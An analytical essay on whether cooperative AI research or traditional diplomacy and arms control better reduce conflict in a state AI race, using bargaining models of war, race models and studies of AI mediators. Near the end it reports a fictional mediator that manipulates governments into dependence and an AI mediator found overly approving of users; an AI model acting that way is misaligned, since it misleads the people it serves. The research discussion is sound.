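# Cooperative AI, diplomacy and arms control as ways to reduce conflict between states in an AI race

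## What is being compared, and why states fight over what they could settle

A state-level AI race is a competition between governments, or between companies they back, to be first to build much more capable AI. Such a race can seriously harm everyone in it. The competitors may fight, come close to fighting, or take risks with half-tested systems that each would gladly avoid if the other did too. Usually some agreement would leave both sides better off, but it is hard to reach and keep.

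Governments already use diplomacy, treaties, hotlines, inspections and other tools of statecraft to deal with that difficulty. Since about 2020, researchers in a growing field called cooperative AI have studied how AI systems could bargain, make binding promises and help others do the same. The question here is whether such technical research can measurably reduce the harm from a race, or whether most of the effect comes from the tools governments already use.

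Some funders, researchers and foreign ministries would act on the answer. A philanthropic funder could pay for a laboratory that studies how AI agents negotiate, or spend the same money on private meetings between former officials of rival countries. A game theorist choosing a problem would want to know whether one that yields an elegant theorem would also produce results a government might use. A foreign ministry could test cooperative AI tools and train staff on them, or assign those staff to the next round of talks.

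The approaches should be compared by leverage, meaning how much a given extra effort would reduce the expected harm from a race. Diplomacy has centuries of practice behind it and AI bargaining tools have almost none, so diplomacy comes out ahead in any comparison of total effect. But a funder wants to know what the next million dollars would change, and by that measure a small field can do better than a large one, or much worse if no government ever uses its tools.

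### What counts as cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out the field's research programme. It was written for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, mostly by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It defines cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It names four capabilities this research should build: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that overcome the temptation to renege, and setting up institutions such as norms or legal systems.

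They were partly motivated by a complaint about their own discipline. The famous successes of game-playing AI, in chess, Go and two-player poker, came in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, so there is nothing to cooperate about. They found that around 10 to 15 per cent of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent research went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics. Most real situations have mixed motives, with interests that partly align and partly clash, and trust and commitment are problems only in those situations.

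Cooperative AI researchers distinguish their field from AI alignment, the work of getting an AI system to want what its user wants. Alignment is a vertical problem, between a person and a machine that ought to serve that person. Cooperative AI takes everyone's preferences as given and works on the horizontal problem among parties with no common superior. Two rival governments are in this position, and their conflict would remain even if each had a perfectly obedient AI.

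Still, the field's founders were not mainly concerned with conflict between governments. Dafoe and colleagues mention disarmament and the avoidance of nuclear war as cooperation problems with enormous stakes, but say that such global problems will not be the field's immediate focus. Their worked examples are self-driving cars and pandemic preparedness. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that worries above all about futures with vast amounts of suffering, comes closer to the subject of war in its research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. But the wars it aims to prevent are between "transformative" AI systems, ones that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and it hopes to prevent them mainly through the design of those systems.

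*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the most recent of the field's large surveys, sorts what can go wrong among AI agents into miscoordination (the agents share a goal and still fail), conflict (their goals differ) and collusion (they cooperate where people would rather they competed). It lists military uses under conflict and notes that some AI systems already recommend actions to commanders in battle. It also stresses that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge.

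Research on cooperative AI can help prevent wars between states only if its results carry over from AI systems to governments. They could do so in two ways. The mathematics of bargaining applies to any agents with partly opposed interests, including governments. Governments may also delegate decisions to AI systems, which would make the interactions between those systems part of the relations between states. Neither route guarantees that a particular result will carry over. For example, a method that requires two programs to read each other's source code doesn't help two heads of government, who can't inspect each other's reasoning in that way.

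How much credit the field deserves also depends on how broadly it is defined. Narrowly, cooperative AI means tools for bargaining, commitment and mediation. A broader definition adds verification technology, meaning hardware and software for checking that parties to an agreement are keeping it. The broader definition has some support in the literature. Dafoe and colleagues think trusted hardware and cryptography may be relevant to commitment problems, and Hammond and colleagues list privacy-preserving monitoring among the promising directions for building trust. But a funder could support verification work, such as tamper-resistant monitors on AI chips, without having heard of cooperative AI.

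Suppose a treaty limits the training of the largest AI models and works only because such monitors exist. On the broad reading, a large share of the benefit belongs to technical research, while on the narrow one it belongs to arms control, which gained a better instrument. Two analysts could agree on every fact about the treaty and still give opposite answers about which approach offers more leverage, so the two readings need separate estimates.

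### The instruments of statecraft

The other side of the comparison is a set of familiar instruments. Diplomacy is talk between governments, in public or through back channels, and most of the other instruments start with it. In mediation, a third party such as a neutral state carries proposals between sides that will not speak frankly to each other. Treaties record what each party will and will not do, and arms control treaties do so for weapons. Inspections let a rival or an international body look for breaches. Hotlines, and the incident channels that some people now propose for dangerous AI events, give governments an agreed way to reach each other quickly when something has gone wrong. Alliances back a promise with a third state's strength. Side-payments compensate the loser in a dispute with money or a concession on another matter. Costly signals, such as stationing troops in an ally's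 territory, show a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would find the sacrifice too great.

### War as a bargain that nobody struck

Comparing cooperative AI, diplomacy and arms control requires a common account of the problem they are meant to solve, and political scientists have one. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the observation that every side in a war suffers losses. Whatever terms end a war, both sides would have done better to accept them without fighting. An account of war therefore has to explain why they did not.

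States in a dispute usually have room for a deal that both prefer to war. For example, states A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A will refuse any settlement that gives it less than 50, and B will refuse any that gives A more than 70, because that leaves B less than 30. Both states do better than war under any split that gives A between 50 and 70.

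That interval is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to war. In general, if the prize is worth 1, *p* is A's chance of winning, and *c*A and *c*B are the two sides' costs of war, the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B, so its width is the sum of the costs. It exists whenever war is costly, provided that the states recognise that there is one true probability of victory, do not enjoy gambling, and can divide the prize finely enough.

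The important quantity is the cost of war relative to the stakes. If the prize is worth 1,000 and everything else stays the same, the range runs from 590 to 610, which is a fiftieth of the prize instead of a fifth. States are in a similar situation when they expect the winner of an AI race to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcomes lastingly. A small misjudgement can then push a demand outside the range. Nuclear weapons have the opposite effect, since they make the costs enormous and the range wide.

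### Private information

If there is nearly always a range of settlements both sides would prefer to war, something must keep states from reaching one or keeping to it. The obstacle is often private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to misrepresent.

Suppose A still thinks it will win with probability 0.6, but B has a secret weapons programme and puts its own chances at 0.7. A wants at least 50. B expects 70 minus the 10 it would lose by fighting, so it wants at least 60. The demands add up to 110, but there are only 100 to share.

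War can also break out when the two sides agree about their relative strength. Suppose both accept the figure of 0.6, but B's cost of war is equally likely to be 5 or 25, and only B knows which. B will accept a demand of up to 65 if its cost is 5 and up to 85 if its cost is 25. A can ask for 65 and be certain to get it, or ask for 85, with an even chance of getting it or fighting. Asking for 85 is worth 85 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.5 = 67.5 on average, so a risk-neutral A does that. Without either side making a mistake, there is then an even chance of a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

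A can't learn B's costs just by asking, because a B with a cost of 25 would say 5, and A knows this. Fearon proves a version of this for a simple model in which statements carry no penalty: unless A picks its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war does not change. His historical example is from July 1914. On the 21st, the Russian foreign minister truthfully told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. This made little impression on Berlin, where the foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was bound to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

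Sometimes a state could prove its strength but would lose it by doing so. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but it could not have convinced anyone just by saying its army was excellent, and revealing the plan would have spoiled it. Some AI capabilities probably have the same problem. A state that has found a new way into its rival's networks cannot demonstrate it without showing the rival what to repair.

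States can get around the problem of cheap talk with costly signals. Building weapons, mobilising troops or staking a leader's reputation at home can all convey resolve, because a government that was bluffing would hesitate to take these steps. But convincing signals often create a real danger of war, so a state may rationally raise that risk to be believed.

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that advanced AI makes information failures worse. He is writing about a war between AI systems and humanity, so some of his argument doesn't apply to rival states. For example, he notes that biological weapons may not harm an AI opponent. Two of his reasons do apply to states. Nobody has a good way to convert scores on AI tests into odds of winning a war, and there is no record of earlier wars with these weapons from which both sides could learn the same lesson.

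Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a good reason to doubt that helping rivals see each other clearly always makes war less likely. In the standard models of private information, states that knew everything about each other would never fight. Yet in the 1930s British leaders began unsure of what Hitler wanted, made concessions partly to find out, and grew readier to fight as they learned more. By the end of August 1939 the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way of accommodating a Germany that wanted to annex land in the east. Britain had learned that there was no deal worth having. A tool that revealed each side's true position would have helped little there, and might have brought the war forward.

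### Commitment problems and stakes that look indivisible

Powell proposes that such cases arise from a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. States have no court or police force above them to enforce the deal.

The simplest case is an advantage to whoever strikes first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than shoot it out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and only 0.45 if B does. A will then attack unless it already has at least 75 − 10 = 65, and B will attack unless A has at most 45 + 10 = 55. No split satisfies both. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is still better for both than a war in which they attack together, but at least one side would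 gain by attacking first. Fearon doubts that advantages this large have often caused wars on their own. Even in 1914, when leaders had extreme views about striking first, they did not conclude that war had to come whatever the diplomats arranged. He thinks smaller first-strike advantages narrow the range of settlements that both sides would keep, which makes every other problem harder to solve.

The usual remedy in game theory is repetition, which deters cheating today with the threat of punishment tomorrow. This doesn't work for the gunslingers, because the one who is shot dead cannot punish the other. Researchers have put a fair amount of work into getting AI agents to cooperate in repeated dilemmas, but success there is little reason to expect cooperation in a race whose loser may never be able to retaliate.

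Commitment also fails when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. AI seems to pose a similar problem, because a state that agrees to hand over advanced chips or stop a training run gives up some of the means to resist the next demand. A state may also start a preventive war because a rival that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise restraint. Powell shows that all these cases share one mechanism, a shift in power so large and fast that no promise about the future can make up for it.

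States may also fight over stakes that cannot be divided, such as a throne. Being first to reach some level of AI can look indivisible too. Fearon accepts this logic but doubts that it matters often, because states can pay the loser or link the dispute to another one. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and as late as 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba to avoid a war with Spain over it.

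Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is not a separate cause. If A and B cannot split the prize, they can still draw lots for it, with a 60 per cent chance for A. The draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while war is worth 50 and 30. A better lottery is always available because war is itself a lottery, with the losses from fighting added. States don't use it because the loser of the draw can reject the result and attack anyway. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if it really binds them. This seems right, and it implies that technical tools for dividing the gains from an AI race, or for compensating whoever comes second, add little until somebody can also make the winner honour the terms.

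### What the rational model leaves out

The argument so far assumes that states calculate correctly, which real governments do not always do. Fearon deliberately leaves out leaders with biases and leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while citizens suffer the losses. He also offers evidence against the importance of one of his own mechanisms, secret information about military strength. If such secrets often mattered, leaders who saw an opponent stand firm ought to conclude that the opponent was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance of that in any crisis, and he suggests that the limits of human reasoning may explain disagreements about strength better than secrets do. The model also fits an AI race imperfectly because it treats each state as a single actor, while private companies hold much of the capability and have their own reasons to hurry.

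A research overview by the Center on Long-Term Risk adds causes of conflict that fit a crisis better than a negotiation. One is noisy observation, which can lead a state to punish an attack or breach that never happened. The overview's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system falsely reported American missiles.

Another cause of conflict is a clash of commitments. Suppose A publicly vows to take no less than 65 of the 100, and B vows to keep no less than 45. Each vow allows some deal in the bargaining range, but no deal satisfies both, and if neither side can back down they fight even though both know the odds. The model does not single out any point between 50 and 70 as the right one. Researchers at the center found a small version of this problem in AI systems. Learning algorithms that cooperate well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma often reached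 outcomes that were bad for both players when the players were trained separately and the game had several cooperative solutions that they ranked differently. Rival governments would probably train their systems separately.

Chance plays a part even when none of this goes wrong. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), a reply to Fearon, argues that the conditions in the rational model are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is almost like explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, researchers can at most estimate how much a mediator, monitor or hotline changes the odds of war, and cannot identify a particular war that it prevented.

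### Which job answers which cause

Technical tools and statecraft both do four jobs, each of which addresses some of these causes. Finding a settlement addresses private information and incompatible vows by giving the sides a way to reach a point in the bargaining range without having to believe each other's boasts. Making promises credible addresses commitment problems and, if Powell is right, indivisible stakes. Checking compliance also addresses commitment problems, because a state has less to gain from breaking a promise when its rival would notice in time to respond. Handling a crisis addresses misperception and accident, where there may be nothing to bargain over and the urgent task is to correct a false belief before somebody acts on it.

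The jobs are unlikely to matter equally. If the main danger of an AI race is that power shifts quickly, tools that only help states find a settlement address a lesser cause of conflict, and tools that make promises hold and expose breaches would help most. If the main danger is a false alarm between two frightened governments, a telephone line between them may be more useful than any of these tools.

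## What a race between states costs

A race between states can do harm in three ways, and a remedy for one may do little for the others. It can lead to war, if one state attacks to stop another from winning or a smaller clash escalates. It can push developers to skimp on safety, making the winning system more dangerous than it had to be. Even if neither happens, the competitors miss out on the benefits of working together.

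Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race could also harm the state that wins it. Whoever controlled a superintelligent system, one far better than people at almost every mental task, would gain enormous power at home, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that democratic checks could contain it. Rival governments have little reason to bargain over this harm, so it matters less when comparing ways to reduce conflict between states.

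### How competition wears down safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published one of the early formal models of an AI race in 2016. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) write in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that in this model, the teams' research capability, enmity and uncertainty about each other affect how much care they take, and so how likely a disaster is.

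In a two-team version, each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress equals its capability minus its safety, and the team with more progress builds the system. The system works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the loser does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

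Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by 0.2 and that enmity is 0.8. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can accept defeat, which is worth 0.2*s* to it, or overtake by dropping its own safety just below *s* − 0.2, which is worth about *s* − 0.2. Overtaking is the better choice whenever *s* is above 0.25, so the leader sets its safety at 0.25, and the race has a 75% chance of ending in disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would each raise it to 0.5. Racing is therefore most dangerous when the teams are close together and enmity is high.

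Less knowledge of capabilities can make a race safer. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.6. The average lead is then 0.2, and if both teams can see both capabilities, the average safety level is 0.25, as before. Now suppose that neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If a team raises its safety by 0.01, it gains 0.01 in the half of cases where it wins, or 0.005 on average. It also lowers its chance of winning by 0.01 ÷ 0.6, and each lost win reduces its payoff by 0.8 times the safety level. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of 0.375. The chance of disaster falls from 75 to 62.5 per cent, because neither team can see exactly how much safety to give up to overtake. Transparency alone may therefore not calm a race.

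The percentages mean little, since they depend on the assumption that safety and speed trade off one for one. Abraham and colleagues also object that the original framework leaves out why the players invest. But some behavioural evidence supports the mechanism. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a stylised race chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what the opponent had done before and on who was ahead, and those who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Differences in risk preference alone could not explain this. The participants were not heads of government under real pressure, and governments have advisers and procedures that may or may not restrain them.

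Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) built a model that includes more of international politics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes it as a mixture of two older ideas. One is the security dilemma of nuclear arms races, in which states weigh the power a weapon gives them against the risk of catastrophe. The other is the patent race, which involves uncertainty and rewards whoever comes first.

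### RAND's neutral model

Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, wanted a model that people who disagree about AI could all use. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. In the model, two countries each choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk, and exactly one of them develops AGI.

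The first country to develop the technology receives *A* and the other receives *B*, which is also positive because the technology spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls below one half, to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm *c* from misuse, loss of control over the system, or instability between great powers.

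For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.3. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 0.7, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. The outcome depends on whether the shared cost is above or below 16.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 56 for that country, 24 for the other |
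| Both accelerate | 50 each | 40 each |

With a cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so they end up with 50 each when they could have had 60. The general condition for this is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*. With a cost of 20, they are in a coordination game. If each expects the other to be cautious, neither gains by accelerating. But if either expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too, because the shared cost falls on everyone as soon as one country accelerates and the second adds nothing to it.

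Governments rarely choose once and for all, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and meanwhile the countries collect interim benefits from ordinary progress. A country gets *C* if both stay at baseline and *F* if it alone accelerates. Caution on both sides is stable if

(1 − *p*)/*p* × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

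With the cost of 10, the large bracket equals 6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, *C* has to exceed *F* by more than 0.67. At 50 per cent, it has to exceed *F* by more than 6. So an agreement that looks secure while AGI is remote can fail as it gets closer. The countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently after any breach. If AGI is remote enough, that threat sustains cooperation as long as the interim benefits of mutual caution exceed those of mutual acceleration, but it only works if each country can detect a breach.

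Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until governments have ways to coordinate that rest on common knowledge of the risks. Their model assumes that both countries see the same risks. If they don't, one optimistic government is enough to start the race. Suppose one government puts the shared cost at 10 and the other at 20. The first will accelerate whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, will follow.

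The result also depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no risk. In the example, if the second country added more than 16 to the shared cost, it would do better to hold back even while its rival raced ahead. In a later RAND model, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) lets existential and systemic risks accumulate and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly models two states that either race toward superintelligence or pause, and calculates how high the costs must be before a pause serves a state's own interest.

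### The dispute over preventive war

RAND's model combines war between great powers, accidents and misuse into a single number. Analysts disagree about how much of that number war should account for.

People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions also imply a risk of war. Nuclear powers are fairly safe from each other today because each could retaliate after an attack. If a rival's project threatened to take away that ability, a state could rationally strike the rival's data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and gamble that the rival would not respond with nuclear ones.

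In their view, a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries did not understand what was at stake, if it could keep the project secret, or if the adversaries thought they could win. The first condition contradicts the starting assumptions, the second is probably impossible at the necessary scale, and the third requires a race so close that nobody can be sure of victory. Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang also take the danger seriously, but they see it as a source of stability, because rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance and the prospect of sabotage would deter the bid. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls their proposal compelling but recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

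Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, are calmer. After working through three scenarios they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find an attack relatively more likely when a state already has AGI and wants to keep its monopoly than when a state wants to stop a rival from getting one. One reason may be that a state with AGI has less to fear from retaliation. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI newsletter, quotes the conditions from the RAND version of their work, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The risk depends on four things:

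- how the balance of power is likely to shift, and whether the shift would leave a state exposed to a hostile rival;
- how well an attack, or another preventive strategy, would work;
- what it would cost, including the danger that a limited strike would grow into a general war;
- whether leaders think that war with the rival, or extreme demands from it, will come anyway.

Preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever builds it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the pressure to attack eases because states that are behind have time to catch up.

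The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Katzke and Futerman assume that leaders believe in a decisive advantage, while Burdette and Demelash ask whether all the conditions are likely to hold together. The main question is therefore what leaders will come to believe. Fearon, whose bargaining model of war the previous section used, doubts that the advantage would be real. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that AGI will not enable a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such a strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys, keep systems off networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Mueller, in the same volume, replies in effect that this may not help, because leaders who fear that a rival is about to be able to disarm them may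 attack even if the fear is groundless.

Some of the remedies need no agreement between states. RAND's researchers suggest dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attack would take more resources and be less useful. A state can build these alone, so any risk they remove should not be counted as a benefit of bargaining tools.

### When one state nears a decisive advantage

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a phase change in AI development could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could then keep indefinitely. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI progress suddenly accelerates. Katzke and Futerman add that the leap would have to be very fast, since rivals could match a gradual one, and would have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

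The prospect of such a leap makes a peaceful deal harder to find, and the bargaining model shows why. As before, state A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. But the prize is now a stream of benefits worth 1,000 over many years, and B is close to an AI system that will cut A's chance of winning to 0.2. War today is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 10 = 590 to A.

Suppose only 100 of the benefits will arrive before B's system does. The best peace A can hope for is all of that 100, plus the most that a stronger B would later concede to avoid a war, which is 0.2 × 900 + 10 = 190. That makes 290, which is less than A expects from fighting, so A attacks. If 500 of the benefits arrive before the system, A can hope for 500 + 0.2 × 500 + 10 = 610, which is better than fighting, so a settlement is just possible. B can compensate A in advance only out of the benefits the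 two states share before the shift, and a shorter wait leaves less to share. A promise by B to be generous afterwards could also make peace better for A than fighting, if A could rely on it.

A race also leaves states less time to negotiate, though that may not be its most serious effect. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a series of RAND exercises about a sudden AGI breakthrough, in which participants' advice to the American government depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who believed that being first would bring an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Negotiators would struggle to be heard in that atmosphere, whatever tools they had.

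The gap between the two countries' AI systems may matter more than which country reaches superintelligence first. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China would expect to lose its government or its place as a great power if the United States alone had superintelligence. But if Chinese systems stayed nearly as good as American ones, either loss would be unlikely, even if the Americans reached superintelligence a week earlier. If so, an agreement that kept the gap small could remove much of the motive for attack without stopping development. In the two-team model, however, a small gap makes development less safe, because a narrow lead leaves the leader little room for caution. The agreement would therefore probably have to cover safety as well.

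Kreps and Brundage, in separate chapters, disagree about whether a faster race would help. Kreps thinks the danger lies in a long period when nobody knows how far a rival has got, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed itself is destabilising, because companies and countries cut corners to keep up. The arithmetic above partly supports Brundage, since a faster race also shortens the period in which the leader can get its rival to wait by offering something in return. But neither can cite earlier cases as evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that the effects on international relations are very hard to predict, because uncertainty about the technology interacts with uncertainty about how societies will respond.

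### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

Most of this literature is about a direct clash between the United States and China. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) examines whether civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states come within a factor of ten of great-power conflict in importance as a source of catastrophe.

Two simple models describe how smaller wars can raise the risk of conflict between great powers. In the first, a particular war escalates step by step. The risk is the rate of such wars multiplied by three probabilities: that great powers join on opposite sides, that their involvement escalates, and that efforts to calm things down fail. The last factor deserves the most attention, because the risk doubles if great powers go from defusing 99 of every 100 dangerous confrontations to defusing 98. In the second model,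 no single war escalates, but many small ones erode trust and so multiply the existing risk of a great-power crisis.

Great powers could be drawn into conflicts in three ways. The first is through allies and proxies. For example, a clash between Chinese and Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal could trigger the American defence treaty with the Philippines. The second is a general worsening of relations, as when military governments in the Sahel expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries. The third is the use of battlefields to test AI weapons, which can speed up the arms race. Kempkey and colleagues think that autonomous weapons, faster decisions and AI-generated disinformation could all weaken the restraints that once kept such conflicts contained, although better early warning might offset some of this effect.

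The main evidence against the view that proxy wars risk escalating into direct war between great powers is the Cold War, which produced dozens of proxy wars and no direct war between the superpowers. Proponents answer that the risk was high and that crisis management contained it. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984. Great powers' commitments to defend an ally failed to prevent escalation by the adversary in 41.4 per cent of 58 cases. The false alarms show that the period was dangerous, but they are weak evidence that proxy wars made it so. Still, the absence of a superpower war does not rule out a substantial risk from proxy wars. If there were forty proxy wars and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of becoming a superpower war, there would still be about one chance in eight of getting through them all without one.

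States also use proxies to stay out of direct wars. Russia fought through proxies in Donbas from 2014, and the worst escalation with the West came after it gave them up and invaded Ukraine openly in 2022. Kempkey and colleagues accept that the increase in risk may be small, and they are more confident that the risk rises than about how much. They do not estimate the risk of great-power war, so a funder cannot learn from their work what share of that risk comes from smaller conflicts.

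### Which of these costs come from failed bargaining

When states lose the gains from cooperation, both end up worse off than they would have been under some agreement, almost by definition. The same is true of preventive war. In the example with 100 of the benefits still to share, both states would prefer a generous settlement to a war, and the settlement fails only because B cannot bind itself to it. Even if a mediator helped A and B understand each other's position perfectly, B still could not bind itself.

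Racing between states causes only part of the harm from cutting corners. In RAND's example, two countries that both accelerate each lose 10 or 20 that an agreement would have saved, and bargaining tools could in principle recover that loss. But the model sets the danger of careful development at zero, which makes any agreement look better than it would be. Some of the real danger would remain even if no state were racing. Some also comes from companies that hurry for commercial reasons, and they would keep hurrying after a treaty unless their governments restrained them.

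Wars that start by accident or false alarm mostly fall outside this group, since there may be no offer to accept or refuse at that moment. Better bargaining could help only earlier, by settling the dispute that brought the two sides' forces so close together.

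## How AI mediators and human mediators help states reach a settlement

Neutral states, great powers, international organisations and private go-betweens have all mediated disputes between governments, usually without the power to impose an agreement. They carry messages, look for trades in which each side gives way on what matters less to it, and keep anger from ending the talks. They also pass on information about strength or resolve that one side would not believe if it came directly from the other.

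Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can already help negotiators word messages, find trades and calm tempers, and several experiments have compared them with human mediators. But passing on concealed information is the task most directly relevant to war, and skill with language helps little with it, because the mediator has to know something the listener does not and the listener needs a reason to believe it.

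### A proposal for AI mediation between countries

In *TASRA*, a survey of the ways AI could harm whole societies, Critch and Russell (2023) suggest that computer scientists could do more for peace than refuse to build autonomous weapons. They could develop AI that brokers peace treaties, and technical methods for sharing control of powerful AI systems so that states have less reason to fight over them. Critch and Russell call the idea a "long shot" and expect any particular attempt to fail, but think the possible gain justifies trying.

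The proposed research starts small, with a video game for two people, Alice and Bob, and an AI assistant called Medi. Alice can see the goal of the game, but Bob, who doesn't know the goal, has the only controller. Alice can write Bob a message, which loses the team points because writing takes effort, or she can pick one of Medi's suggested messages without a penalty. The team's score is Bob's score in the game minus the penalty for Alice's writing, so Medi does well by learning which short messages Bob needs. This is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in which several players work for one shared score while each sees only part of the situation.

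Alice and Bob want the same thing in this game, so Medi is learning to interpret rather than to mediate. Critch and Russell would then give each player its own goals and let Medi propose a "contract" that takes effect if both accept. The game resembles a dispute between states only at that stage, because a player may then gain by misleading Medi about what it wants.

They also see a danger in mediators that are good at closing deals. People with different beliefs will accept a bet that only one can win, so a mediator can get both sides to sign by offering each something it wrongly expects to be valuable. Suppose two governments are dividing 100 in benefits from advanced AI, and each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of being first. An equal split gives each of them 50. A deal that gives 80 to whichever is first and 20 to the other looks better to both, since each expects 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 ×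 20 = 56. Both would sign, but the one that came second would get 20 and want to reopen the terms.

Critch and Russell illustrate another failure with a story, "The Corrupt Mediator". In it, many governments negotiate through a company's software, which learns from how much people use it. The software keeps settling small disputes in ways that please the officials involved, while the agreements grow so complicated that the governments cannot manage without it. Trade slowly declines and wars become more frequent. The story is fiction, but it is a good reason to be careful with the evidence on AI mediators, because much of that evidence concerns how users felt.

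### Messages, trades and tempers

Mediators often talk to each side separately before bringing them together, but many skip this step for lack of time. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34 per cent skipped substantive preparation in civil cases and 61 per cent in family cases. Their system uses several copies of one language model for this preparation. One copy estimates what each participant wants, one holds the conversation, one checks each reply before it is sent, and one writes a report for the human mediator.

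Bergen and Kraus tested an AI mediator on 38 students preparing for a dispute among roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty students talked to the system for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, and the system estimated the students' preferences with 36 per cent less error than the professionals did. But the system was too agreeable. About 37 per cent of its messages expressed approval of what the student had said, against 19 per cent for the humans. Students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to the system, and as less important after talking to a person. In a further experiment, Bergen and Kraus cut the share of approving messages to 17 per cent by rewriting the system's instructions. The other roommates were fictional and no negotiation followed,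 so the experiments don't show whether the preparation would have led to more settlements. A foreign ministry should still worry about the agreeableness, since diplomats who rehearse with a system that approves of their demands may become less willing to compromise.

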